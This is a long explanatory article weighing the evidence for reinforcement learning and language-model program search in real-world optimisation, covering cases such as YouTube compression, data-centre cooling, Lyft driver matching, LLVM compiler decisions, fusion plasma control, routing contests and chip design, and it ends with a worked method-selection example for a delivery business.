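The researchers, from DeepMind and Google, tested the controller on 3,062 five-second clips at a fairly low resolution. The baseline was the default rate control in libvpx, an open-source program for the VP9 codec. At equal PSNR, which is based on pixel-by-pixel error, the better of two versions made the videos 6.28% smaller, with a standard error of 0.19 points over five seeds. At equal VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers notice, the saving was only 1.88%. Training had rewarded PSNR, so much of the gain may be invisible to viewers. However, the controller exceeded the size limit in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx, and the savings figures don't reflect this.

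DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average reduction of 4% in the data rate after a launch on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". It does not state the size of that portion, the quality measure, the baseline settings or how much the saving varied. Kahn (2022), in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, described the result as a 4% reduction in the data YouTube needs to stream. That would hold for the whole site only if the controller handled all its traffic.

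The missing details matter because video is unusually easy to test. YouTube can encode the same video with both methods and compare the files, without a comparison group. The 4% is plausible given the laboratory result, but outsiders can't tell how closely the two measurements correspond. It is also unclear from public sources whether YouTube still uses the controller. DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, an undated web page, says the systems now help with real-world problems, which is too general to settle the question.

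### Cooling data centres and other buildings

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) is the source of the best-known figure in this field. Its neural networks learned to predict a data centre's energy efficiency, temperature and pressure from past sensor readings, and the system used these predictions to recommend settings. This was supervised prediction, not reinforcement learning. The published evidence was a graph of a typical day at one data centre, in which energy overhead fell when the recommendations were on and rose when they were off. The reversal makes coincidence less likely, but one day is weak evidence of the saving over a year. The announcement also describes the saving as both "up to 40 percent" and a consistent 40%, which are different claims.

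Evans and Gao added that the saving was 15% of the overhead in power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy use to that of its computers. If a site has a PUE of 1.12, the rest of the site uses 0.12 units of energy for every unit the computers use. Cutting that overhead by 15% lowers it to 0.102 and the total to 1.102, a saving of 1.6%. But eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% reduction in overall energy use. Data Centre Magazine (2026) attributed the 40% to reinforcement learning across Google's worldwide data centres, and reported a 15% improvement in PUE itself. For the site in the example, that would mean a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because a site's total energy use can't be less than that of its computers.

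In 2018, DeepMind and Google let a later system control the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that the improvement over performance before AI control grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They measured the power used per unit of cooling, which adjusts for demand but not for the weather, and producing cold water takes less energy in winter. Operators had also learned better practices from the earlier recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the new controller added to what operators could by then have done themselves.

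The best published evidence comes from two commercial facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, describes trials at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Their controller, BCOOLER, learns to predict how much energy the cooling plant will use after each possible action. Every five minutes it compares up to 100,000 combinations of settings, rejects those likely to break a limit and usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It is a reinforcement learning system because it occasionally tries other settings and retrains every day on the results.

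BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site, so each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar temperature and demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept to the comfort and safety limits about as well as the rules did. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so the baseline was probably better than a typical plant's.

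These savings apply to the cooling plants, not to the buildings' whole electricity bills, and neither percentage comes with a margin of error. The trials also left out part of the year, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near its limits and the controller has fewer choices. Its results improved during the trial, but Luo and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was more data, software fixes or cooler weather. The cause of the rise from 12% to 30% in Google's data centres is similarly unclear.

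*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they are not a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres, for lack of a public primary source that establishes the method. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres in 2018. This is reasonable evidence that the 2018 system used reinforcement learning, but not that the original 40% came from it.

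Other operators have since adopted the idea. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning with a simulator reduced energy and water use in the company's data centres. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) still described the 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark, but cautioned that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what an operator can save at another site. There seems to be no public measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how much Google's or Trane's controllers now save, or how widely they run.

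### Matching drivers with riders at Lyft

Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company Lyft decides which waiting requests to pair with which available drivers. A classical method can find the set of pairs with the highest total value, but valuing a pair is difficult because a ride also moves the driver to a place with better or worse prospects.

Azagirre and colleagues used reinforcement learning to estimate V, the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. Leaving aside cancellations and the discount for later earnings, a ride is worth

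fare + V(destination) − V(current place).

Suppose a driver is in a place worth $165. A $20 ride to a quiet suburb worth $150 has a value of $5, while a $15 ride to a busy district worth $180 has a value of $30. The system updates V continuously from actual trips, so a sudden shortage of drivers on New Year's Eve raises the estimates that same night. Lyft's engineers chose a weighted sum of simple factors for V because they considered a deep network too opaque for such a critical system.

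In 2021, Lyft ran a switchback experiment for a month across all its regions. In the simplified form that Azagirre and colleagues describe, one method, chosen at random, runs for the first hour of each pair, and the other runs for the second. The methods swap hours the following week, so each runs in every hour of the week. Lyft discarded the data just before and after each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch to the new method, so measuring its full effect required periods of more than four hours and a longer experiment.

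Compared with Lyft's existing matching system, the new one reduced the share of requests left without a driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%. The share of five-star rides rose by 1%. These appear to be relative changes, so if, for example, 5% of requests had been left without a driver before, a 13% reduction would bring that to 4.35%. Lyft introduced the method in all its regions later that year.

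The experiment's design suits the problem well, and Lyft's engineers had refined the baseline for years, but the evidence has gaps. Nearly all the researchers were current or former Lyft employees, and they give no margins of error. The trial took place during the pandemic recovery, when drivers were scarce and good matching mattered most. The trial compared the new method with Lyft's old one, but not with a system that learns V from past data and updates it weekly, as earlier ride-hailing systems did. The results therefore support using V more strongly than they support learning it in real time.

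The best-known figure, more than $30 million a year in additional revenue, is less certain than the changes in service. It comes from Lyft's "internal estimation models", which convert a month's results into a yearly amount. Because it is revenue rather than profit, it doesn't subtract the cost of almost two years of development. The gain is roughly 1% of Lyft's 2021 revenue of about $3.2 billion. Azagirre and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Lyft was still developing the method, but there appears to be no public account of its use in 2025 or 2026.

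### Compiler decisions at Google

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. It decides whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program larger, but it may also let the compiler remove steps that are unnecessary in that place. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler system, makes this decision using rules that engineers have tuned for years.

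In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced those rules with a neural network. It receives 11 numbers about each call and outputs yes or no. The existing code carries out the decision, so a bad choice can waste space but should not break the program. The network first learned to imitate LLVM's rules, then improved through policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with the reduction in program size as the reward.

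Engineers can measure this gain without a trial on users by compiling the same program with both methods and comparing the sizes. On the Google search software used for training, the network made the code 4.95% smaller than LLVM's strongest size setting did, and added about 1% to compilation time. The network also reduced the size of other programs, and still did so four months later, after both the programs and the compiler had changed. Google employees did most of the measuring, but the code is public, and a demonstration on public software gives similar reductions.

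Speed is harder to measure because it varies between runs. A second decision is which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. For this, *MLGO Regalloc* (Brevdo, Li and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second on selected Google applications, though others may have gained less. *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM* (Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, 2022) gave Google's headline figures as improvements of "up to" 20% in size and 1.5% in speed.

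MLGO has the clearest record of continued use among the four cases. *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')* (Trofin) dates its use in Fuchsia, an operating system for Google's home devices, to about 2020 and its use in Chrome on Android to 2022. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, October 2025) lists both uses as still in production, along with its use in Google's search app for Android. The change log of the training code in the Fuchsia repository shows that work continued into 2026.

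The training method is less clear. *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* (VenkataKeerthy, 2025) lists three methods for the inlining network: a policy gradient, evolution strategies (which test random changes to the network's parameters) and imitation. Google's continued use of MLGO is therefore good evidence for learned compiler decisions, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

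### What adoption proves

Use in production, such as AlphaChip in Google's chips or AlphaDev's routines in libc++, shows only that a method is good enough for the job and that its owner considers it worth the upkeep. Companies often present such use as proof that the method is superior, but the owner has usually compared the method with the previous system, not with every alternative.

MLGO is a good example because Google later tested an alternative. Chen and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, the language-model program search described earlier, to write an inlining rule in ordinary code. Across more than ten production applications, the rule reduced program size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. This shows that a system can be used successfully for years even when an equally good method is possible, in this case one with only 143 lines of readable code. It doesn't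 show that program search is better, because the network was two years old and nobody had retrained it. The paper that followed the talk, *Magellan* (2026), describes experiments on Google's internal version of the compiler, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly.

One defence of using adoption as evidence is that firms rarely keep costly systems that don't pay. This is partly convincing, particularly when a system has visible running costs and is easy to replace. Google's engineers could return to LLVM's hand-written rules by changing a setting, yet they kept MLGO in several products for years. Such continued use is better evidence of a real benefit than a launch announcement, which comes before most of the maintenance.

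However, the reply doesn't show that the investment paid off. Suppose a system cost $10 million to build, costs $1 million a year to run and saves $1.5 million a year. The owner should keep it, because the $10 million is already spent, but recovering that money will take 20 years. Owners can also be wrong about the saving, especially if they rely on a before-and-after comparison.

A small maintenance burden can also go unnoticed. In *Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis*, Grossman (2025) proposed removing a part of MLGO that had supported an abandoned form of reinforcement learning. It had been unused for a couple of years but still needed some maintenance. This shows that a component isn't necessarily useful just because it is in a working product, though one leftover component doesn't refute a claim about costly systems. Public examples are also a biased sample, because companies announce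 launches far more often than they announce switching something off.

### What an announcement must state

Before anyone can use a company's figure to judge a method or predict a saving elsewhere, the announcement needs to state:

- the quantity measured, and its share of the total cost, energy or running time;
- the baseline, including its version and whether anyone had tuned it;
- the design of the comparison, its dates, the number of users, sites or switching periods, and any data left out;
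- the average gain with a margin of error, instead of the best case;
- the effect on other things that matter, such as picture quality, comfort or waiting time;
- how much of the operation uses the method, and whether it was still in use on a stated date;
- how the system was trained, and what it cost to build and run;
- who took the measurements, and whether an outsider can check them.

A short paragraph can report most of this, as in this invented example for a cooling system: "From March to May 2026, at two of our twelve equal-sized sites, we alternated daily between a controller trained by reinforcement learning and our newly tuned rules. Cooling energy was 9% lower on the learned controller's days (95% interval: 5% to 13%), and room temperatures stayed within limits equally often. Cooling uses 10% of each site's power, so this saves 0.9% of total power at the two sites and 0.15% across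 the company. The system cost $400,000 to build and costs $50,000 a year to run. An outside engineer checked the meters, and both sites were still using the controller on 1 December."

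## When to use reinforcement learning and when something else

Reinforcement learning suits decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. Lyft's matching program, for example, has to commit a driver before anyone knows who will request a ride ten minutes later. A trained policy still applies after an unexpected event, whereas a fixed plan has to be recalculated. A delivery round with known addresses has no such uncertainty, and programs that build it one stop at a time do so only because their designers chose to treat it as a sequence of decisions.

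Four other conditions favour reinforcement learning:

- **A fast and faithful simulator.** Training takes thousands or millions of attempts, which few real systems can supply. In video compression, the codec itself can score every attempt. In chip placement, the proxy cost hardly predicted timing, and more training can't correct that.
- **Many similar instances.** They spread the cost of training, as in the break-even formula. A compiler faces the same kind of inlining decision in every program it translates.
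- **Answers within milliseconds.** A trained network needs only one evaluation per decision if, as with YouTube's video controller, the search took place during training.
- **No strong specialised solver.** Lyft had no ready-made program that could value a driver's future position. For tours, LKH-3 leaves a learned solver almost nothing to gain.

The last condition can outweigh the others. If a specialised solver already returns near-optimal answers in the time available, a learned solver can add little, however good its simulator is.

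### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma, a gas hot enough for fusion, away from the walls. An elongated plasma is unstable and can hit the wall within milliseconds, so the controller has to adjust the magnets continually.

Engineers conventionally calculate in advance which coil currents should produce the desired plasma shape. They then design separate feedback loops for the plasma's current, position and shape, each reacting to the difference between the measured and desired values. No sensor measures the shape directly, so another program must reconstruct it in real time. A new shape can require a lot of redesign.

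In 2022, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these loops with one small neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning entirely in a simulator, rewarding it for matching the target plasma shape and current. To make training in the simulator more reliable, they varied quantities that physicists know only roughly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, and penalised states that the simulator models badly.

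The networks held the plasma in several shapes on the real machine, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The conventional controller still started each experiment and handed control to a network once the plasma had formed.

The main gain was flexibility, since a new shape needed a new reward and more training but no new feedback loops. In 2023, Brendan Tracey and colleagues listed the method's drawbacks compared with conventional control, including imprecise shapes, a lasting error in the plasma current and long training for each task. Conventional loops remove lasting errors by keeping a running total of past errors, and Tracey's team gave the network a similar total. This and other changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and made training at least three times as fast. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results. But these improvements are relative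 to the 2022 networks, so they don't show that reinforcement learning controls an ordinary plasma better than well-designed loops do.

Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning on a task for which conventional control is weaker. They trained a policy for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid tearing, an instability that can end the plasma abruptly. No physical simulator was fast and accurate enough, so they trained the policy on a neural network fitted to past experiments. The policy adjusted the plasma's heating and shape to keep the predicted risk of tearing low, and the plasma stayed stable in their demonstrations. A simulator fitted to data is reliable only near the conditions in that data.

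### Contests between learning and operations research

Open contests avoid the weak baselines of many published comparisons because each team tunes its own method. Teams from operations research, the field that developed most classical methods, have won the best-known contests on routing and rescheduling.

In the 2020 Flatland challenge, entrants wrote programs to run trains on a simulated rail network where trains break down at random. The task involved sequential decisions under uncertainty and had a fast simulator, so reinforcement learning should have had a good chance. Jiaoyang Li, Zhe Chen and colleagues won with a classical method. It planned routes one train at a time, repeatedly replanned small groups of trains, and fixed the order in which trains pass each point so that a breakdown couldn't cause a deadlock. They scored about 297.5, compared with 214.2 for the best reinforcement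 learning entry. In the 2021 edition, the best reinforcement learning entry scored only 27.9. A later reinforcement learning system reached 125.3, which its developers described as comparable to the second or third classical entry.

Coordinating hundreds of trains is hard because one bad move can block a whole line, although simulating them is easy. Classical planners can check a plan for collisions before any train moves, while a reinforcement learning policy has to learn to avoid collisions.

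Data mattered a great deal in Amazon's 2021 last-mile routing challenge, but the winners used it to state the problem better and solved it with a classical method. Entrants were given thousands of past routes and had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. Drivers often depart from the shortest tour, for example to finish one neighbourhood before starting the next. William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun studied the past routes and turned the drivers' habits into constraints. They then used a local search based on LKH, Helsgaun's tour solver, and penalised tours that broke those constraints. They won the $100,000 first prize with an error score of 0.0248, compared with 0.0353 for the runner-up, where 0 would be a perfect match.

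A method combining a neural network with a classical solver won the dynamic part of the 2022 EURO Meets NeurIPS routing contest, in which orders arrived during the day. Léo Baty, Kai Jungel and colleagues trained the network to give each waiting order a value, and the solver then chose which orders to deliver now and by what route. The network learned by imitating plans computed with knowledge of the whole day's orders, not by reinforcement learning.

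The contests of 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested programs that people or language models wrote. In July 2025, an OpenAI system came second to Przemysław Dębiak in the heuristic final of the programming competition AtCoder. That December, an agent from Sakana AI beat more than 800 entrants to win one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. In the 2026 chip placement contest, the leading entries with published descriptions used classical methods.

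### Learned choices inside classical solvers

Baty and colleagues' winning entry is a hybrid in which a network makes one kind of choice and a classical solver does the rest. This division protects the user from the network's mistakes, most clearly when the solver is exact.

Suppose a solver must decide how many vans to station at each depot. It first allows fractions, which makes the problem easy, and finds a solution with 3.4 vans at one depot. It then splits the problem into a part with at most three vans there and a part with at least four, which is called branching. If several depots have fractional numbers, the solver has to pick one to branch on. Every valid plan lies in one of the two parts whichever depot it picks, so a poor choice makes the search longer but doesn't invalidate the proof of optimality.

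A rule called strong branching tests many candidates before each split, which keeps searches short but makes each choice slow. In 2019, Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a much faster network to imitate it. On large synthetic instances, the network beat the expert-designed rules in the open-source solver SCIP. The task is harder for reinforcement learning, because a single run may contain thousands of splits and the reward comes at the end. Christopher Parsonson and colleagues reported in 2023 that their reinforcement-trained rule came within 20% of an imitation-trained one. In 2025, Paul Strang and colleagues adapted MuZero's learned model to branching and beat earlier reinforcement learning rules on four standard problems. A faster SCIP is useful to its users, but in FrontierCO, SCIP was still well behind Gurobi even with the best branching network.

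In a heuristic solver, which does not prove optimality, a network can instead choose which part of a solution to rebuild. Large neighbourhood search removes some customers from their routes, puts them back one at a time in the best available places, and usually keeps the result if it is better. Reinsertion allows only legal positions, so the routes stay valid even if the network removes the wrong customers.

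André Hottung and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network called NDS to choose which customers to remove. The network makes only this decision, the one for which good rules are hardest to write. Given equal running time, NDS found solutions up to 0.3% better than those of SISRs, a classical program of the same type that removes stretches of neighbouring stops. That is a small margin over a very strong baseline, and NDS also needed a graphics processor, but the result is among the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve routing.

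### Searching for programs with a language model

In December 2023, DeepMind presented FunSearch, which searches for a short piece of code to solve a problem instead of training a network to do so.

1. A person writes a program that solves the problem except for one missing function, and a second program that scores the results. For packing boxes into containers, the missing function might rate each container for the next box.
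2. The system picks a few high-scoring versions of the function from its archive and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The system runs this version on test instances, discards it if it crashes or breaks a rule, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The cycle repeats, up to millions of times, in several separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over the archive.

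FunSearch found packing rules that beat two standard ones, and a larger solution to a problem in pure mathematics than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, which found the new method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, uses stronger models than FunSearch, revises much longer programs and can optimise several scores at once.

Unlike AlphaZero's network, the language model in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keeps the same parameters throughout the search. The search stores everything it learns in an archive of programs and uses the score only to decide which ones to keep. It needs no differentiable objective, value estimates or training examples, but it relies heavily on what the language model learned beforehand. The finished program runs without the language model.

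AlphaEvolve's best-documented saving at Google shows why this matters. A data centre wastes capacity if a machine has spare processors but no memory left, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines. If a job needs a share x of a machine's free processing power and a share y of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(x + y + x/y + y/x),

and the job goes to an available machine with a high score. Suppose a job needs two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free has x = y = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free has x = 0.5 and y = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The last two terms are smallest when x and y are equal, so the rule prefers machines where the job uses up both resources evenly.

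According to DeepMind, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity compared with the rule it replaced, and by May 2025 it had been in use for over a year. DeepMind also said the team preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. An engineer can copy a one-line formula into another system. They can also read it to check for odd behaviour, such as a division by zero when a job needs no memory, whereas they would have to run a network to check it for the same fault.

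AlphaEvolve also made one of the kernels used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. All these figures come from Google, which gave no margins of error.

### Program search for delivery routes

*VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025) combines program search with large neighbourhood search. A language model writes two functions, one that selects the customers to remove and one that sets the order in which to put them back. A fixed program reinserts them and keeps the routes valid. The search starts from 100 versions. Each round prompts the model to combine a good version with a weaker one, taking most ideas from the good one, and to make small changes to the ten best.

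The score is the average cost of the solutions plus 0.0002 for every line of code. With costs around 37, the penalty for a 200-line program adds about 0.1%, similar to the margins between the best solvers. The penalty kept programs short and more than halved the amount of text the model had to process.

The table compares *VRPAgent* and NDS with SISRs on random test instances. Each figure is the percentage difference in cost from SISRs, so a negative number means a lower cost. All three programs had 60, 120 or 240 seconds on one processor core, depending on instance size, and NDS also had a graphics processor.

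| Problem | NDS: 500 customers | 1,000 | 2,000 | *VRPAgent*: 500 customers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited loads | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Limited loads and time windows | −0.30 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Optional customers with prizes | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.32 |

The trained network was better at 500 customers, and the written programs were better at the larger sizes, although the difference was not statistically significant at 2,000 customers when load limits were the only constraint. The search had used only instances with 500 customers. Hottung and colleagues suggest that code works at other sizes because it doesn't pick up incidental features of its training instances, whereas a network can.

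Each of these programs was the best from ten searches on its problem, chosen on separate validation instances. Each search generated up to 1,700 programs and tested each one for 20 seconds on each of 64 instances, so ten searches could take about 6,000 core-hours. The language model was cheap, at nearly $20 for a search of half the usual length with Gemini 2.5 Flash and under $2 with an open model that did almost as well.

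When the model received the best program for limited loads as a starting point, its searches for the other two problems began with better programs and ended with better ones on average. Three routing experts, all co-authors, found the code fairly easy to follow after a language model had added comments and tidied it.

### Training the model that writes the programs

Reinforcement learning can be used here too, with the language model as the policy and a whole program as its output. One version, described at the start with the search for records, continues training the model on a single problem. *AHD Agent* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write better heuristics for many problems. Before it answers, the model can test a draft, examine the instances or compare its code with earlier attempts. The reward is the final heuristic's improvement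 over a given one, or −1.5 if the program fails and −2 if there is no program.

On tours of 100 cities, the small trained model's heuristics produced tours 17.1% longer than optimal after about 13 tests. ReEvo, an evolutionary search with a much larger untrained model, reached 17.7% after 100 tests and cost about six times as much. For delivery routes, the gap was 21.2% for the trained model and 26.6% for ReEvo. On another delivery task, where the heuristic guides a simulated ant colony, the trained model did worse than two of the rival searches.

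Training reduced the computation needed for the search, but the heuristics remained poor. POMO, also trained by reinforcement learning, had gaps of 2.8% and 3.8% in the same tests. Most of these tasks require a simple rule for picking the next stop, which limits how well any program can do. *VRPAgent* placed its generated code inside a strong search method, and that choice probably matters more than how the language model was trained.

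*Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses trained policies to guide a language model that writes heuristic programs. While a program builds a schedule, the system compares its choices with those a trained network would make in the same situations. The system then gives the language model typical disagreements between the two, and the language model revises the program. For job-shop scheduling, the network was trained by reinforcement learning on stored schedules.

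On instances with ten jobs and ten machines, the resulting programs finished all jobs in 913 time units on average, compared with 977 for the adviser and 955 for the best classical dispatching rule tested. ReEvo reached 921 without an adviser, so most of the gain came from program search. The final program ran about seven times as fast as the network, which is useful to a factory that wants a readable rule and has no graphics processor.

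### Language-model agents in chip design

Engineers describe circuits in code, so program search can also be tested on circuit design. In a newer example, OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its language models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its own AI chip, and in products of the chipmaker AMD. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives the main figures (凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026)). The models' changes reduced the cell area of Jalapeño's vector units by about 13% and its matrix units by about 10%. One multiplier became 15% smaller and needed one clock cycle instead of two. For AMD, the models rewrote parts of a flagship graphics processor that engineers had already optimised, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%.

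Tom's Hardware reported this as a 14% improvement of the whole graphics processor in its headline, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026). The 14% is the best result on selected blocks, so the gain for the whole chip must be smaller unless every block improved equally. AMD has nevertheless included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture, which is good evidence that the changes are correct and worth having. OpenAI began this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, so we can conclude little from the result about training a policy to design chips, as AlphaChip did.

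Those successes came from expert teams working on existing circuits. Agents that must carry a design from a written specification to a finished layout fail more often. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, in 396 runs. Only 25.0% of the digital and 35.2% of the analog submissions passed every functional and physical check. Those that passed often improved substantially on the baseline designs. Some agents had a valid design but broke it while trying to improve it. In a similar case in *AIChipBench* (2026), an agent started with a correct accelerator that produced 3.999 tokens a second and ended with one that failed the tests and produced 3.803.

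A classical optimiser avoids this by keeping the best valid solution found so far. The same precaution would help here, except on tasks where agents never reach a valid design. On a deliberately difficult benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the best agent, based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

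### Choosing a method for 200 daily deliveries

Suppose a wholesaler delivers to about 200 customers a day with ten vans. Orders close at 10 p.m., drivers need their routes by 5 a.m., and driving costs £3,000 a day. The figures are invented, but the order of the decisions would suit most problems.

1. **State the cost and the rules.** The wholesaler wants fewer paid hours, so the program needs realistic travel times, loads and opening hours. If drivers regularly change their routes, the planner should ask why and add the missing rule, as the Amazon winners did.

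2. **Run a good existing solver.** The wholesaler has seven hours, and free programs such as PyVRP handle loads and time windows. On 32 public instances with 100 to 250 customers and limited loads, SISRs averaged 0.12% above the best-known solutions, and *VRPAgent*'s program 0.13%, which is not a significant difference.

3. **Work out what a better solver could save.** If the wholesaler's solver is equally close to the best routes, closing the whole gap saves about £3.70 a day, or £1,100 over 300 working days. That would not pay for a few days of an engineer's time, let alone the training and upkeep of a network. Time windows may make the gap larger, so the planner should let the solver run ten times as long on some past days and see how much the routes improve.

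4. **If a rule doesn't fit the solver, change as little as possible.** Perhaps frozen goods must leave the van before fresh ones. A programmer or a coding agent can add this to an open-source solver. If the results are poor, a search like *VRPAgent*'s can look for better removal rules while fixed code checks every route. A search of 20 rounds would need up to 320 core-hours of testing.

5. **Look for decisions that depend on the future.** Reinforcement learning becomes a serious candidate if the wholesaler starts to accept orders during the day. A van that takes a distant order at noon may be unable to serve three nearby ones at two o'clock. The planner could train a value estimate on simulated days drawn from past orders and let the classical solver build the routes, much as Lyft does with drivers. The baseline should be the same solver, rerun after every order without a learned estimate.

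6. **Check whether speed really requires a network.** Customers who order online might want an immediate offer of delivery times. With 200 stops and ten vans, a new stop fits in about 210 places, and an ordinary program can try them all in less than a millisecond. A network would have to earn its place by judging which slots to keep free for later customers.

For the wholesaler as described, with all orders known by 10 p.m., the procedure ends at step 3 with the existing solver.
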